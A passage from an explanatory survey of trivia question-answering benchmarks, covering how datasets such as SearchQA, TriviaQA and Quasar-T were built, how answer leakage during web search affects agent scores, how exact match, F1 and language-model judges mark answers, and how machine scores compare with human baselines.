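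They also ran their own systems every week. On the first year's 1,470 questions, asked without answer options, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave an exactly correct answer 15.3 percent of the time from memory, 34.6 percent with the news articles, and 13.3 percent with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia result shows that the gain came from what the articles said, not simply from being given extra text. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the same comparison would work with any current model.

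Kasai and colleagues also sorted the answers from the first six weeks by hand. The best system answered 52 percent of the questions correctly. For 34 percent, the search failed to find the needed information, and for another 13 percent, it found the information but the model still answered incorrectly. An answer-string filter would have hidden most of these errors.

Some questions about the week's news can be answered without reading it. When Microsoft retired its Internet Explorer browser, one quiz asked what year the browser first appeared. About a tenth of the RealTime QA questions were of this kind. Multiple-choice questions are also easier to answer without reading. GPT-3 chose the right option from memory 44.9 percent of the time, far more often than it produced the right answer without options.

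Such questions become less useful as newer models learn about the events. The original RealTime QA dataset ends in January 2024. The NeoQA team collected 660 more questions from the same quizzes, up to September 2024, and tested models on 2,208 questions in all. Accuracy fell steadily as the questions became more recent. The team thinks this is mainly because the models knew less about recent events, although the later questions may also have been harder. *OKBench* (2025) adds that a benchmark of this type depends on other people continuing to publish quizzes.

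LiveBrowseComp uses questions written by people instead. In May 2026 it had 335, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The questions were based on entries in databases of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The benchmark excludes widely reported events because a model may learn about them within days through later training. Reviewers then searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones and discarded a question if they found a replacement for every recent page.

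Usually only part of a question is new. One example starts with a software flaw disclosed in 2026, whose severity score leads to an older flaw of the same type in an email marketing tool. The answer is the year of the older flaw, 2020. That flaw might be in a model's training data, but the model couldn't identify it as the right one without the recent clue.

Without tools, all the models scored below 2 percent on the new questions. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. The paper's summary reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the individual models' scores imply drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points. The open models also ranked differently than on BrowseComp, with GLM 5.1 falling from first to third and DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last to second.

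To check whether the drop came from harder questions, the researchers had people attempt both sets using web search. These people solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones. This is good evidence that the sets are about equally hard for people, though an agent may struggle with different things. The advantage of recent questions is temporary, because by December 2026 the facts behind them are more than six months old, and a model trained more recently may know some of them.

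### When the agent searches the live web

Even when a benchmark uses recent questions, an agent that searches the live web can find the answers on a quiz page or in a public copy of the benchmark. Dunn and colleagues tried to solve the problem of search results that give away the answer in 2017, when they built SearchQA. SearchQA's files and the LiveBrowseComp questions are both on Hugging Face. A builder who stores search results can filter them once, but an agent on the live web gets new results with every search.

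Wang and colleagues call it search-time contamination when an agent finds the benchmark's own questions or answers on the web during the test. They distinguish three levels. In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include addresses associated with the benchmark, such as a dataset page, even if the agent never opens them. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the wording of the question or the passage behind it, but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, it retrieves the question and the answer together.

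They detected leaks at the metadata level with a program that compared addresses with a list of dataset platforms, exam sites and benchmark names. For question context, the program measured the longest shared run of characters. For explicit answers, they used a language model to judge whether the retrieved text gave direct evidence for the answer. On one benchmark that people had also checked, this last method found 83.3 percent of the leaked answers with no false positives. Like TriviaQA's filter, the address check misses sites that are not on its list and flags pages that leak nothing.

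Wang and colleagues tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. It retrieved explicit answers most often for MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, finding them for 507 of 2,089 questions (24 percent). For MedQA, which comes from the US medical licensing exam, the figure was under 3 percent.

They conclude that contamination can raise scores by up to 4 percent. That figure seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. The agent scored 24.83 percent on all 149 and 20.78 percent on those for which no benchmark address appeared in its search results. But it retrieved an explicit answer for only three questions. Even if it would have got all three wrong without those answers, they added only two points to its score. The rest of the difference may come from which questions led the agent to benchmark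 addresses. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse when a benchmark address appeared, perhaps because it searches longer on hard questions and so sees more pages.

The published figures for MedMCQA allow a rough estimate of how much leaked answers raised the agent's score. The agent correctly answered about 95 percent of the questions with a leaked answer and about 85 percent of the others. If it would have done equally well on both groups without the leaks, the leaks raised its overall score by about 2.4 points, from 84.9 to 87.3 percent. Web search raised the score by almost 15 points in total, so most of the gain probably came from legitimate pages.

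Wang and colleagues also tracked the agent's answer from one step to the next, which gives better evidence than comparing different sets of questions. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 19 percent of cases at the step where it found a leaked answer, and in 79 percent one step later. They counted a step with no answer as wrong, which lowers the first figure.

To allow for timing, they used a Cox model, a method from medical statistics for studying how soon an event happens. Here, the event is the agent's first correct answer:

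chance of a first correct answer at step t = baseline chance at step t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃)

Each x represents one level of leakage and changes from 0 to 1 once that leakage occurs. The b values are estimated from the data, and exp(b) is the factor by which a leak multiplies the chance. For explicit answers, this factor ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six benchmarks. For metadata, it was below 1 on five of the six, so seeing a benchmark address did not by itself help the agent.

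Frequent leaks do not always raise the score much. In a test on 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without, so the leaks can hardly have added more than two points. Leaks would probably add little on trivia too, since models already know most of the answers. They would still make it impossible to tell how well the agent searches, because it earns the same point for finding a copied answer as for finding good evidence.

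Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved check in March 2026 flagged 11 more contaminated BrowseComp problems, and that the company lowered the model's score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection, that developers publish the full record of searches and visited pages, and that benchmark owners restrict access to their questions. A closed collection helps only if the questions did not come from it. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers for the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78 percent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Restricting access works for questions written specially for a test, but it is too late for *Jeopardy!* clues and pub-quiz questions, which were on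 the web before anyone made a benchmark from them.

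## Scoring the answers

SearchQA has 27,248 test questions, so a program has to score the answers. The usual programs only compare words, so they would reject "Clemens" when the expected answer is "Mark Twain", which a quiz host can accept.

### Exact match and token F1

TriviaQA and Quasar-T use the same two measures as SQuAD, exact match (EM) and token F1. The program first normalises both the system's answer and the reference answer. Lewis and colleagues list the usual steps: change capitals to lower case, strip punctuation, remove articles ("a", "an" and "the") and tidy up the spaces. Exact match is then all or nothing:

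EM = 1 if the normalised answer and the normalised reference are identical, and 0 otherwise

Token F1 gives partial credit. It ignores word order and counts the words that the two have in common:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

An answer's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that are in the answer). If a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest score. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

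The reference answer to the TriviaQA question about the 1961 commando film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign is *The Guns of Navarone*, which normalises to the three words "guns of navarone".

| Answer | After normalisation | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guns of Navarone." | guns of navarone | 1 | 2 × 3 / (3 + 3) = 1.00 |
| "It was the 1961 film The Guns of Navarone" | it was 1961 film guns of navarone | 0 | 2 × 3 / (7 + 3) = 0.60 |
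| "Force 10 from Navarone" | force 10 from navarone | 0 | 2 × 1 / (4 + 3) = 0.29 |

The second answer is correct but scores 0 under exact match and only 0.60 under F1, because it is a full sentence. The third is wrong because it names the film's 1978 sequel, but it still scores more than 0.25 under F1 for the word "Navarone".

The definition of "exact match" varies between papers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses the term for two strings that are identical character for character, and calls the normalised version "quasi-exact match". *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) ignores capitals but mentions no other normalisation. Under either definition, "Guns of Navarone" would not match "The Guns of Navarone".

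These measures work as well as they do because quiz answers are short. SearchQA's answers average 1.47 tokens, and 17,056 of its test questions, or 63 percent, have a one-word answer. A short answer such as "Klingon" can be written in few ways, so a program can mark the whole test set in seconds at almost no cost, and anyone who repeats the marking gets the same score. MS MARCO's answers, which editors wrote in their own words, need looser measures of overlap. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of datasets and metrics, lists two for MS MARCO, ROUGE-L and BLEU-1, which come from research on summarisation and translation.

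### Right answers marked wrong

Short answers can still have more than one correct form. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger cite a SearchQA clue about a man whose article on his riverboat days grew into *Life on the Mississippi*. The reference answer is "Mark Twain", but they point out that the young writer's name was Samuel Clemens, which most metrics would mark wrong. EM and F1 both give "Samuel Clemens" zero because it shares no words with the reference, while "Mark Antony" would get an F1 of 0.50 because it shares the word "Mark".

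Numbers also cause scoring problems. When Dhingra and colleagues tested people on Quasar-T, the scoring program penalised them for typing "0" where the reference was "zero". The researchers called the metrics "far from perfect" but thought comparisons between systems might still be meaningful.

That holds if scoring errors affect all systems about equally, but they don't always. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger compared two strong SQuAD systems whose F1 scores were almost four points apart. They took 100 questions on which the higher-scoring system had won and read both systems' answers. In 56 cases the two answers were essentially identical, in seven the reference list left out a correct alternative, and in five the question was bad. So about two thirds of the wins were spurious. They did not check the questions on which the higher-scoring system had lost, so we can't tell from this sample how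 much of its lead was real. The higher-scoring system may partly have learned where SQuAD's annotators tended to start and end an answer.

### Accepting more forms of an answer

The simplest remedy is to accept more reference answers. When a TriviaQA answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, Joshi and colleagues also accept the other names that Wikipedia records for the same subject. TriviaQA therefore averages 13.7 references per question, while Lewis and colleagues counted 1.2 for *Natural Questions* and 2.4 for WebQuestions. Researchers still score TriviaQA this way. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), for example, counts a match with any alias as correct.

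Aliases would probably have solved the Mark Twain problem but not the "zero" problem, because Joshi and colleagues accept only the given answer when it is a number or a free phrase. Aliases also can't help with answers that are partly right or too wordy. In Joshi and colleagues' sample of 100 BiDAF errors, three were valid answers missing from the list of accepted answers, three had a wrong reference answer, and 12 were partly correct, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars", which gets an F1 of 0.67.

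For wordy answers, researchers often use a looser rule that accepts any response containing a reference answer. This would count the full sentence about *The Guns of Navarone* as correct. It would also accept "either Mark Twain or Bret Harte", so a system could raise its score by listing several guesses.

### Asking people to decide

Quiz organisers plan for disputes. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger give the example of a Quizbowl question whose answer is "potential energy". In the notes, the writer tells the moderator to accept specific types, such as electrical potential energy, to ask for more detail if a player says only "energy", and to reject "potential" on its own. If a dispute goes beyond the notes and the tournament director can't settle it, both sides agree on a written summary, and outside experts rule on it without knowing which team is which. *Jeopardy!* has a similar process. One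 contestant answered "endoscope" to a clue about a fibre-optic instrument that surgeons use to look inside a patient. A panel of judges later ruled that this term, though more general than the expected answer, was also correct.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger suggest running benchmarks the same way. All teams would submit their systems at once, the organisers would publish the questions and answers, and teams could protest rulings before anyone calculated the scores. This would need a new, smaller test set every year.

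People mark answers to trivia questions very reliably. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues had three people mark 1,200 answers to TriviaQA questions, and on average each agreed with the majority 98.5 percent of the time. But marking by hand is slow. At ten seconds an answer, one person would need 76 hours to mark one system's answers to the SearchQA test. If a program first accepted the exact matches, and these made up 60 percent of the answers, the rest would still take 30 hours.

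### Training a program to recognise equivalent answers

An answer-equivalence model approximates these human decisions. Its developers collect pairs of answers, have people label each pair as equivalent or not, and train a fairly small language model on the labels. The model takes a question, a reference answer and a new answer, and estimates the probability that the two answers mean the same thing.

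Such a model takes little compute to run, and a fixed copy gives the same answer the same score whoever runs it. It should handle differences in wording well, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". Recognising Samuel Clemens as Mark Twain is harder because it requires a fact that a small model may not have learned. A model trained on pairs of short phrases may also do badly on chatbots' long replies.

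### Language models as judges

Large language models encode far more facts and can judge answers without special training. The researcher gives the model the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and asks for a one-word verdict, "correct" or "incorrect".

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA with 13 judges, which marked the answers of nine other models to 400 questions. They measured agreement with people in two ways, as a simple percentage and as Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

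π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On the π scale, where 100 is perfect agreement, people scored 96 and the best judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, scored in the high 80s. These judges' totals differed from the human totals by up to five points. Exact match scored only about 32. The rule that accepts any response containing a reference answer scored only 64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. A simple rule may therefore be enough to tell which of two systems is better, even if it gets both scores wrong.

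In 2024, models used as judges typically erred by accepting incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3 percent of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9 percent of underspecified ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" instead of "Edward VI". Some weaker judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question, and many judges sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the reference list.

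Those judges are now obsolete. More recent studies report these rates of agreement with people, though none of them is about trivia alone:

| Study | Answers checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *AMA-Bench* (2026), on the memory of AI agents | 300 | 92.7% |
| *Beyond Case Law* (2026), on legal questions | not stated | 88.3% |
| *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), on questions that may be ambiguous | 30 | 97% |

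The highest figure is the least certain because it is based on only 30 answers, with a single error, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 83 to almost 100 percent. For the 300 answers in *AMA-Bench*, the margin is about three points either way.

*Beyond Case Law* also reports the direction of the errors, which matters more for the final score. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8 percent of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9 percent. It therefore marked 62.1 percent of the answers correct, while people marked 72.0 percent correct, a difference of about ten points despite an agreement rate of 88.3 percent. Scott's π, calculated from these figures, is about 74. The judge typically erred by rejecting answers that were factually consistent with the reference but less specific. This strictness contrasts with the leniency on TriviaQA, so researchers can't assume that a judge will err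 in the same direction on a new dataset.

Judges also make errors when they disagree with the reference. The one judging mistake in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* was of this kind. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer that fitted a more obvious reading of the question. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied such conflicts with 13 judges. They replaced the reference with a wrong answer and asked each judge to mark one response that matched the new reference and one that matched the original. A judge that follows the reference should accept the first and reject the second. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, about what guessing would give. Judges most often erred by rejecting the response that matched the wrong reference. More detailed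 instructions did not solve the problem.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not remove the weakness. Their results support this for model size, but other changes seem to have helped a great deal. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. The ordinary version of one Qwen model lost up to 49.3 points, while the version that reasons before answering lost at most 13.8.

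Whether a judge is wrong to ignore the reference depends on the test. In the control that swaps "Klingon" for "Dothraki", the judge has to accept "Dothraki". But if the reference is an error from a quiz website, the judge may be right to overrule it. Correcting the reference is a better solution, because every system then gets the same treatment.

A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of two groups. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The choice probably matters much less for trivia than for the quality of a summary, because people nearly always agree on whether a trivia answer is right. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) evaluated 54 judges on 1,994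 answers to questions from six benchmarks, using three annotators per answer. It notes that its annotators were all North American and that their judgments may reflect this.

### Two ways of reporting SearchQA results

Even papers that use only simple string matching can be hard to compare. Dunn and colleagues reported both accuracy on SearchQA questions with one-word answers and an "n-gram" F1 score. They had built one model for single words and another that could produce phrases. Later papers often reported exact match and F1 over the whole test set instead.

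It is unclear which questions the n-gram score covers. Dunn and colleagues wrote that they tried the phrase model "on the whole set", which would include questions with one-word answers. *A Question-Focused Multi-Factor Attention Network for Question Answering* (2018) treats the score as covering only questions with multi-word answers. It compares its own score of 56.6 on those questions with Dunn and colleagues' 22.8 and reports a huge improvement. Much of the improvement is probably real, but the two scores may come from different sets of questions.

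*Densely Connected Attention Propagation for Reading Comprehension* (Tay, Luu and colleagues, 2018) gives results for one model under both conventions. The model scored 62.2 for single-word accuracy and 70.8 for n-gram F1. Over the whole set, it scored 56.8 for exact match and 63.6 for F1. A reader who saw each pair of scores in a different paper would think that one model was five to seven points better than the other.

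The two pairs can't be converted into each other either. If the 70.8 covers only multi-word answers, the F1 over all questions should be at least 0.626 × 62.2 + 0.374 × 70.8 = 65.4, since F1 is never lower than exact match, but the reported figure is 63.6. If the 70.8 covers the whole set, it should equal the 63.6. Tay and colleagues most likely trained or processed the model separately for each convention.

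TriviaQA's scoring can also mislead. Its web version scores each page separately, so a question with six web pages counts six times, while the Wikipedia version counts each question once.

Most of this confusion would be avoided if papers always reported exact match and F1 over every question in the standard test set, counting each question once, and gave figures for subsets only next to those two. They should also give the number of questions, the normalisation steps and the source of the accepted answers. For SearchQA, one line is enough, such as "EM 61.0, F1 67.5, all 27,248 test questions, SQuAD normalisation, one reference each". The number of questions matters because scores from small samples are imprecise. *Profile-Then-Reason* warns that with 50 questions, a difference of less than about ten points may be due to chance.

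If a language model judges answers, it should judge only those that string matching has rejected, since some judges reject even exact copies of the reference answer. Benchmark builders should name the model and its version, publish the prompt, and have people check a few hundred of its verdicts on the systems being compared. They should report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each system, because a judge that is stricter with one system's style of answer can change which system scores highest.

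## Comparing machines with people

A score of 50 percent can be good or bad, depending on how hard the questions are. All three teams therefore published a human score alongside their first machine scores, and later researchers treated the human score as the score to beat. But each team tested people differently and with few participants, so the three human scores aren't directly comparable.

### Thirteen students on SearchQA

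Dunn and colleagues recruited 13 volunteers from a master's programme in data science at New York University. A web page showed each volunteer a clue with its snippets, and the volunteer answered by clicking words on the screen. Each had up to 40 minutes to answer as many questions as possible. The team divided the volunteers at random into two groups. One group got only questions with one-word answers, while the other also got questions with longer answers.

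The volunteers answered 47 questions each on average, or about one every 51 seconds if they used all their time. Most people take around seven minutes to read a whole context of about 1,850 tokens, so the volunteers must have skimmed the snippets or stopped at the first plausible answer.

The group with one-word answers got 66.97 percent right. The mixed group got 42.86 percent exactly right and had an F1 score of 57.62. Dunn and colleagues had expected higher scores. They suspected that the fragmentary snippets were hard to read and that the volunteers got tired.

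They also concluded that questions become harder as answers get longer. That is probably true, but it can't explain the whole difference between the groups. About 63 percent of the test questions have one-word answers. If the mixed group had done as well on those as the other group, its score would have been 42 percent from those questions alone, and it would have to have gotten almost every longer answer wrong. More likely, the mixed group also did worse on the one-word answers, perhaps because its members didn't know how many words to click. Someone who clicks "George Washington" when the stored answer is "Washington" gets no credit for an exact match. The 15-point difference between the group's exact match and F1 scores suggests that many of its answers were partly right.

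There are two ways to estimate the margin of error. The simpler one uses the number of answers. Thirteen people gave about 614 answers, or roughly 307 per group if the groups were similar. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of answers. This gives a margin of about five points for both groups. But it treats every answer as independent, and answers from the same person are not, because some people are better at the task than others. The safer method treats each person as one observation:

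margin = t × s / √k

Here s is the standard deviation of the individual scores, k is the number of people, and t is about 2.5 for groups this small. Dunn and colleagues report standard deviations of 8.16 points for the group with one-word answers and 10.43 points for the mixed group. With six or seven people in each group, the margins are about eight and ten points.

The average scores per person were 64.85 percent on one-word answers and 43.85 percent on the mixture. These differ slightly from the averages per question because some people answered more questions than others. The true average for students like these could be anywhere from 57 to 73 percent on one-word answers and from 34 to 54 percent on the mixture.

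### The tests for Quasar-T and TriviaQA

For Quasar-T, Dhingra and colleagues gave random questions from the validation set to one keen trivia player and between one and three other people. The trivia player answered from memory and got 54.7 percent exactly right, with an F1 score of 60.4. The others, who could use a search engine on the sentences collected for the dataset, got 51.5 percent exactly right, with an F1 score of 60.6.

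Dhingra and colleagues took this to mean that non-experts can match experts if they can search. The result is suggestive, but it depends on a single expert and few questions. The volunteers also labelled each question by subject. These labels cover 144 questions, so the scores probably come from no more than that. If so, the margin of error is at least eight points, far more than the difference between the two scores.

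TriviaQA's human scores come from the check described earlier, in which one person answered a question only if the documents contained enough evidence. Joshi and colleagues report that this was true of 79.7 percent of questions for Wikipedia and 75.4 percent for web pages. The person's accuracy was nearly identical, at 79.6 and 75.3 percent. Apparently, this person got almost every question right when the evidence was there and missed the other 20 to 25 percent because the documents lacked it.

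| Test | People | What they could use | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, one-word answers | 6 or 7 students | The snippets, for about 51 seconds per question | 67.0 | not reported |
| SearchQA, mixed answers | 6 or 7 students | The snippets, for about 51 seconds per question | 42.9 | 57.6 |
| Quasar-T, expert | 1 trivia player | Memory only | 54.7 | 60.4 |
| Quasar-T, non-experts | 1 to 3 volunteers | A search engine for the dataset's sentences | 51.5 | 60.6 |
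| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 1 annotator | The documents, with instructions to abstain if evidence was lacking | 79.7 | not reported |
| TriviaQA, web | 1 annotator | The documents, with instructions to abstain if evidence was lacking | 75.4 | not reported |

SearchQA's human score measures how well people pick answers out of messy text under time pressure. Quasar-T's two human scores measure one person's general knowledge and a few people's ability to search. TriviaQA's human score mostly measures how often the answer-string filter kept documents that didn't answer the question. TriviaQA's higher human score therefore doesn't mean that its questions are easier for people than SearchQA's.

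None of these human scores is an upper limit for machines. Every SearchQA context contains the answer string, so a perfect system could score 100 percent. Dunn and colleagues offered the human score only as a guideline. Dhingra and colleagues gave a similar warning, since their expert was limited by what one person knows and their non-experts by what the search engine found.

A machine can also beat TriviaQA's human score without reading better than the annotator, because it can guess when the evidence is insufficient, whereas the annotator had to abstain. The reading model BiDAF was right on about 14 percent of the web documents with insufficient evidence, by the rough estimate given earlier. A system that matched the annotator on documents with sufficient evidence and BiDAF on the others would score about 79 percent on web pages, compared with the annotator's 75.4.

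### The first machine scores

Dunn and colleagues tested two programs on SearchQA. The simpler one ignored the clue and picked the word with the highest TF-IDF score, which favours words that are frequent in one text but rare elsewhere. It found 12.7 percent of the one-word answers, and the correct word was among its top five choices for 49.0 percent of the questions. It did this well without the clue because Google had already selected the snippets to match the clue, so words connected with the answer tended to recur in them.

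The other program was the attention sum reader, the neural network that adds up the scores of repeated words. It found 41.3 percent of the one-word answers, and the version that could produce phrases had an F1 score of 22.8. People were ahead by 26 points on one-word answers and by 35 points on F1.

Dunn and colleagues call this gap "significant" in their introduction, but in their discussion of the results they say that the reader trails people "by a rather small margin". "Significant" fits the numbers better, because the 26-point gap is about three times the margin of error and the reader's F1 score was less than half the human one.

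The gaps on the other two datasets were also large. BiDAF got about 40 percent of TriviaQA's answers exactly right and trailed the annotator by 39 points on Wikipedia and 35 on web pages. It scored below 50 percent even on the verified questions, all of which the annotator answered correctly.

BiDAF often made mistakes on TriviaQA that a careful reader would avoid. One question asks for Truman Capote's last name before his stepfather adopted him. The text says that he was born Truman Streckfus Persons and that Joseph Capote later adopted and renamed him, but it words this differently from the question. In the sample of 100 errors, 29 involved this sort of rewording, 18 were on questions that required combining several sentences, and in 11 the model confused similar names. BiDAF's accuracy also fell from 50 percent on questions of up to five words to 32 percent on those of 20 words or more.

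On Quasar-T, BiDAF had an F1 score of 28.5, compared with 60.6 for the people who could search. It did about as well as people on questions about sport, but much worse on history, religion and language, and on questions whose answer was a number or date.

### How the gap closed

Machines overtook the human score on SearchQA within seven months. The table gives test-set scores, except for the human results on Quasar-T, which come from the development set.

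| System | SearchQA, exact match | SearchQA, F1 | SearchQA, one-word accuracy | Quasar-T, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 28.6 | 34.6 | – | 28.5 |
| BiDAF with rewritten clues | 38.7 | 45.6 | – | – |
| R³ | 49.0 | 55.3 | – | 41.7 |
| R³ with re-ranked answers | 57.0 | 63.2 | – | 49.6 |
| DecaProp | 56.8 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 46.9 |
| People | 43.9 | 57.6 | 67.0 | 60.6 |

Buck and colleagues built a program that rewrote each clue in 20 ways and closed about two thirds of the exact-match gap between BiDAF and people. They used the mixed group's per-person average, 43.9 percent, as the human score.

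*R³* (2017) introduced a system, also called R³, in which one component ranks the passages and another reads them. The two learn together by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. The paper's tests included Quasar-T but not SearchQA. In their November 2017 work on combining evidence from several passages, Wang and colleagues ran R³ on SearchQA and got 49.0 percent exact matches, five points above the human score.

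It is doubtful that R³ had overtaken people, because its five-point lead in exact match is within the ten-point margin of error. R³ was also slightly behind on F1, with 55.3 against 57.6, but Wang and colleagues left the human F1 score out of their comparison. Their own system, which re-ranked the answers from R³, had a clearer lead, beating the human exact-match score by 13 points and the human F1 score by almost six.

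Tay and colleagues reached nearly the same result in 2018 with a single model, DecaProp. Whether it beat people depends on which of the two ways of reporting SearchQA results is used. Its exact-match score over the whole test set is 13 points above the human score, and its n-gram F1 is 70.8, compared with 57.6 for people. On one-word answers it scores five points below the students, a gap too small to be meaningful with so few students.

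Progress on Quasar-T was slower. Both the re-ranking system and DecaProp scored more than ten points below humans on F1. In 2020, *Knowledge-Aided Open-Domain Question Answering* reported an F1 score of 62.2 on the development set, just above the human 60.6. But that score appears to be for the filtered questions, while Dhingra and colleagues seem to have drawn their volunteers' questions from the full set. If a system can only copy from its text, 62.2 on the filtered questions corresponds to about 43 on the full set, well below the human score.

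Wang and colleagues also ran R³ on TriviaQA in the standard test format. Its exact-match score was 50.9 percent on Wikipedia and 63.0 percent on web pages, compared with 79.7 and 75.4 percent for the annotator. Language models have since scored above 80 percent from memory, but those scores aren't comparable with the annotator's because the annotator could use only the documents.

### What the machines were better at

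One simple method from Wang and colleagues took the 50 most likely answers from R³, which often came from different snippets, and returned the most frequent one. This alone raised the exact-match score on SearchQA from 49.0 to 54.2 percent, ten points above the human score. Counting works well because, on average, 16.5 of the 50 snippets for a SearchQA question contain the answer. A student with 51 seconds per question can't count candidates across 50 snippets as a program can.

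Counting helped much less on Quasar-T, where it raised the exact-match score from 35.3 to 37.1 percent. Only about 15 of the 100 sentences for each Quasar-T question contain the answer.

Wang and colleagues' other main method, which is closer to reading, joins all the passages that mention a candidate answer and uses a neural network to estimate how much of the question they cover together. One Quasar-T question asks which children's programme first appeared in November 1969 and won a record 122 Emmy Awards. R³ answered "Great Dane", because some passages described a famous cartoon dog that first appeared on television in September 1969. The passages about *Sesame Street* covered the awards and the young audience, so the re-ranking system chose the right answer. This method raised the exact-match score on Quasar-T to 40.6 percent, which suggests that combining evidence provided a benefit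 beyond that of simple counting.

Buck and colleagues found signs that BiDAF relied heavily on matching words. The clues released with SearchQA are in lower case and lack common words such as "the" and "by". A clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi becomes "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". Their program learned to rewrite it as "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" Almost all its top rewrites began with "What is name", and many repeated important words. A person would find these harder to understand than the original clues, but using just the top rewrite for each clue raised BiDAF's F1 score from 34.6 to 36.8.

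The researchers suspected that reading tests of the time mostly required pattern matching and judging which text was relevant. Their experiment supports this for BiDAF, but they did not test the stronger systems that scored higher than people.

The machines also had more practice, because they trained on almost 100,000 clues with their stored answers and could learn from them how much of a name to include. Dunn and colleagues mention no practice for the volunteers. For the re-ranking system and DecaProp, F1 was only six or seven points higher than exact match, compared with 15 points for people, so part of the machines' advantage on exact match probably came from having learned the expected form of an answer.

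DecaProp also had less text to work with than the students. It read at most 700 tokens per question, well under half of an average context, while the students had all the snippets. The shorter text did little harm, because Google tends to rank useful pages first. Buck and colleagues found that the top ten snippets contained the answer for about 90 percent of questions. The students might have done better with ten snippets than with 50.

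SearchQA's results show that by late 2017, trained programs could extract short answers from repetitive search results more accurately than students working quickly. These results are poor evidence that programs understood text better than people. On TriviaQA, where a person could read whole documents and had to check the evidence, the same generation of systems was still far behind people.

### Quiz comparisons since 2025

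Newer comparisons test language models that answer from memory, and the models usually score far higher than people. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) used 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app, which records how many players answer each question correctly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 95.0 percent right, while the players averaged 41.6 percent.

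The 53-point gap overstates the difference in knowledge. Players in the app race to answer and can buzz before the question is complete, so many of them answered after only part of it, while GPT-4o had the whole question. When GPT-4o got only the first quarter, its score fell to 44.2 percent, close to the players' score. This isn't a fair comparison either, because players choose when to buzz and the model had to answer at a fixed point. Sugiura and colleagues also note that they don't know how skilled the players were.

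The marking favoured the model too. Another GPT-4o program accepted variant spellings of the model's answers, which raised its score from 83.6 to 95.0 percent. The players' scores came from the app, and the researchers did not re-mark their answers in the same way.

The study is more useful for showing which questions are hard for people and which are hard for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 96.6 percent when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87.3 percent when it did not. Players scored almost the same on both groups of questions, at 41.9 and 40.5 percent. One question asks for a portable light used in camping whose name comes from the Ancient Greek for "torch". Two thirds of players correctly answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

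*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found a similar mismatch with French trivia. Five French speakers answered questions on the six topics where language models did best and the six where they did worst. People's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. On their worst topics, the models scored close to random guessing at every level, so a question labelled "easy" for people may not be easy for a model. However, choosing topics by the models' scores makes the models look unusually weak on those worst topics, so the results don't establish who is better at French trivia overall.

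*Jeopardy!* shows the same pattern. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, a model small enough for one consumer graphics card correctly answered 67.0 percent of all 529,939 clues without retrieved text. Its score fell only slightly as dollar value rose, from 71 percent on easy clues to 64 percent on hard ones. It scored lower on wordplay (58 percent) and on the final clue of each game (48 percent).

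Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, answered 96 percent of 300 clues from the full collection and 95 percent of 300 clues broadcast from 2025 onwards. The small model's training data ended before the newer clues were broadcast, but Opus 4.8 is a later model and may have trained on some of them. Its 95 percent is therefore weaker evidence of how well it answers unseen clues than the small model's 65 percent.

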